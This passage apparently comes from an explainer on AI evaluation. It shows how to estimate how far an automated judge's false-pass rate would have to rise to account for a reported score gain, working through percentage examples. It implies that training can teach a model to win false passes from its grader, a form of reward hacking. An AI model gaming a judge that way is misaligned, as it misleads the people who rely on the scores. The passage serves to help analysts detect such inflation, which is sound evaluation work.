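None of these proves that a gain is false. A reader can learn more by calculating how much the judge's false-pass rate would have to rise to produce the whole gain. If true success and s stayed the same, that rise equals the measured gain divided by the share of runs that fail. For the shop, it is 9/0.60, or 15 points, which training could easily cause. Had the score gone from 45% to 85%, the false-pass rate would have had to rise by 67 points, from 0.15 to 0.82. The largest shift between two models' answers described earlier was 51 points, from 0.32 to 0.83, so a 40-point gain is probably at least partly real, even if nobody audited the judge.
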